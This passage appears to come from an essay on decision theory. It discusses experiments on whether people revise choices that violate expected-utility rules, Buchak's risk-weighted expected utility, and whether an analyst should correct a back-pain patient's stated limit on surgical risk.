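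Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted their choices to follow six rules, including independence and transitivity. The researchers explained each rule using coloured circles to represent unknown gambles. People who selected a rule agreed to let it determine one of their choices, possibly for real money. To check whether people would accept any rule they were offered, the researchers also included the opposite of each one, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". People selected the real rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time.

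They then answered 33 questions about gambles, which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them. Those who had selected a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Each person then saw where their choices conflicted with the rules they had selected, with an explanation. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. The researchers later repeated the test with 500 people online, but only for the independence rule.

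| Rule the person had selected and then broken | Changed her choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposites of the six rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(The remaining cases involved both changes at once, or changes that left a conflict.)

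In the laboratory, when people's choices conflicted with a real rule, they changed the choices far more often than they gave up the rule. When the rule was the opposite of a real one, they more often gave up the rule. This suggests that they considered many of their original choices mistakes. But the share of conflicts that ended with a change of choice varied widely between rules. It was highest, at 79%, for the rule that someone who chooses A over B should do so again when asked the same question. Breaking that rule is unreliability, and few people would defend it. The share was only about a third for independence, the rule on which correction with prospect theory depends.

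The online results are worse for independence. People were exactly as likely to change their choices to fit its opposite, a rule that almost nobody would defend after thinking about it, as to fit independence itself. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to less attentive participants, and those who did worse on questions about the instructions were more likely to select the opposite rule. The same pattern would appear if some people accepted whatever rule was on the screen. People who scored above average on a test of reflective thinking, and so were better at catching their own errors, were no more likely to change their choices to fit independence. They did so in 27% of conflicts and gave up independence in 30%, compared with 36% and 17% for those who scored below average.

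Low revision rates are also hard to interpret. Stochastic dominance, one of the six rules, requires people to choose one gamble over another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level and a better chance of reaching some. It was the most popular rule, selected by 90%, but people changed their choices to fit it in only 29% of conflicts. They probably still wanted the better gamble but didn't see why the rule applied, or didn't want to spend more time on it.

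To make the rules easier to understand, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, broke independence down into six simpler rules. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement. One of the rules requires the same choice whether a gamble is shown in two stages or as the equivalent single stage. When a student's choices conflicted, the researchers showed her both and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way or differently. She could then change either choice, both or neither. About half the time, they followed the same procedure with choices that were already consistent, as a placebo.

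Of these students, 237 returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They revised conflicting choices 46.0% of the time, but consistent ones only 1.9%. Over the two sessions, conflicts between differently described versions of the same choice fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of possible cases, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

The placebo shows that students didn't change their answers whenever someone asked them to look again. They may still have been deferring to the researcher, since a student who sees two conflicting answers can guess that the researcher would like them to match. Better evidence against deference is that reconsidering made no difference on one rule, which concerned whether a comparison with what might have happened should affect a choice. Students who were only trying to please should have changed their answers to fit this rule too. The exception also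 involves a reference point, as loss aversion does, so some reference-dependent choices may reflect what people want even after they think about them.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that the random error in students' choices fell by 70%, but they found no systematic change in average risk aversion. The estimate was noisy and the gambles involved no deaths, so it isn't a direct test of the correction for back pain. But that correction predicts that people will accept more risk, as well as choose more consistently, once they see their mistakes, and researchers could test that.

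Revisions of this kind could reveal a preference the person already had, create a new one, or come from deference. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the recent experiments as involving some form of "education" or "preaching". Researchers could better test for deference by giving some people an equally polished argument for the opposite rule, as the online experiment partly did. They could also check whether the change lasts by asking new questions weeks later, before mentioning the rule again.

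Telling an old preference from a new one is much harder, but this doesn't always matter. If the woman with back pain reconsiders and decides she would accept a 30% risk, her surgeon can act on that decision even if she formed the preference that afternoon. The difference matters when nobody can ask the patient. An analyst who corrects an old survey answer for an unconscious patient is predicting what she would have concluded, and needs evidence that people like her reach that conclusion without being steered toward it.

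### Whether rational people must follow expected utility

The experiments on revision assume that breaking a rule of expected utility may be a mistake. Some philosophers reject this. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak argues that people may reasonably care about the spread of a gamble's outcomes as well as their average. On her view, two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, yet give different weight to the worst case without either being wrong.

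Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, values a gamble with a chance p of the better of two outcomes at

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. Expected utility is the special case in which r(p) = p. A cautious person might have r(p) = (p + p²)/2 and utility that is linear in money. An 80% chance of $4,000 is then worth 0.72 × 4,000 = 2,880 to her, so she prefers a sure $3,000. A 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 480 and a 25% chance of $3,000 is worth about 469, so she prefers the 20% chance of $4,000. Buchak's theory allows this pair of choices, even though it violates expected utility theory.

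The formula has the same form as the rank-dependent model that fitted Harrison and Swarthout's data, but Buchak offers it as a standard for rational choice. With this r, the woman's utility for living with back pain is r(0.85), or about 0.79. An operation with a 25% risk of death has a utility of r(0.75), or about 0.66, so she should refuse it. For any r that rises with p, she should accept the operation only if the risk is below 15%, as she said. An analyst who adopts Buchak's standard may therefore measure her utility for living with back pain as below 0.85 and still have no reason to overrule her.

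The best-known reply concerns choices made in stages. Suppose this cautious person has a 25% chance of getting to play a game in which she chooses between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. Before she knows whether she will play, she prefers the 80% chance and would pay a little to have it. If she gets to play, she prefers the sure $3,000 and would pay again to switch back. She has then paid twice for something she could have had for nothing. She can avoid this by sticking to her plan, but she must turn down what she now prefers. If she knows she won't stick to it, she may pay to remove the option, like the walker who takes a detour around the doughnut shop. Someone who follows expected utility never has this problem.

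Another reply is that a bad run matters less when there are many gambles. If 1,000 patients have an operation with a 25% risk of death and their outcomes are independent, almost certainly between 200 and 300 will die. A health service that chooses by the average can be fairly sure of getting it, so the spread gives it little reason to choose differently. The woman will have the operation only once, so the case for expected utility is stronger when corrected utilities guide public spending than when they guide her own decision.

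Defenders can also say that any reasonable dislike of risk belongs in the description of the outcomes. If she would spend the night before the operation in terror, her terror is part of the outcome of having it. This is a fair point, but an analyst who redescribes outcomes freely has no grounds for correcting anything.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the criticism further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that rational agents need not follow expected utility theory, which requires, among other things, that a person can rank every pair of options. Someone may reasonably be unable to rank an apple against a chocolate bar. The usual objection is that she could lose money by swapping an apple and 10 cents for the chocolate, and then the chocolate for an apple alone. She can avoid the loss without ranking the snacks, by remembering what she has given up and refusing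 anything worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

An analyst can still treat circular preferences and violations of stochastic dominance as mistakes without deciding whether rationality requires independence, because Buchak's theory also forbids them. Thoma's suggestion that inconsistent choices can be permissible trade-offs also has little force here, since a dominated gamble offers nothing in exchange for its worse odds.

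### Settling a particular case

The case for correction is strongest when a person has misunderstood the facts. If a surgeon says the risk is 5% and the patient hears 50%, her refusal doesn't show whether she would accept a 5% risk. He can detect the error by asking her to repeat the figure. Arithmetic errors are almost as clear. A patient who needs two operations, each with an independent 10% risk of death, may think her total risk is 10%, when it is 19%. Both errors fit Bernheim's definition of a mistake, and the correct figure doesn't depend on what the patient wants or on which theory of rational choice is correct. If she is available, the surgeon should tell her the correct figure and ask again, because a formula could only estimate her new answer.

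Probability weighting can be an error of this kind or an attitude to risk. To find out which, the analyst could show the woman with back pain a picture of 100 patients, 15 of whom die, and check that she understands it. If she says she had imagined more deaths and now accepts a higher risk, she had misjudged the probability. If she understood the figure all along and keeps her limit, the weighting describes how much she cares about a small chance of dying. That weighting still violates expected utility theory, but it is consistent with Buchak's theory.

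To test for loss aversion, the analyst could change the starting point and keep the outcomes the same. He might ask her to imagine that the operation is already booked, and find the risk at which she would cancel it. If she would go ahead at a 30% risk when it is booked but wouldn't book it at more than 15%, her answer depends on the description. He can then show her both answers and ask which she stands by. She may decide that the booking shouldn't matter, which would be good evidence of a mistake. If she instead gives the same answer both times, because she thinks losing her life would be far worse than living with back pain, he has no sign of a bias to remove.

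The full correction predicts that her limit should end up at about 43%, and the partial ones predict 25% and 28%. The two partial predictions are too close to tell apart with one patient, so researchers would need to test groups, showing some people only the picture and others only the new starting point. A third group should reconsider without help, to show how far answers drift on their own. A correction would pass if people moved clearly further towards its prediction than the third group did, and gave similar answers to a new question some weeks later.

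Suppose the woman goes through all of this, understands the risk, and still won't accept more than 15%. An analyst could still recommend the operation at 25%, but he could no longer say that she would agree if she saw her mistake. He would be applying expected utility to someone who has considered the choice it implies and rejected it.
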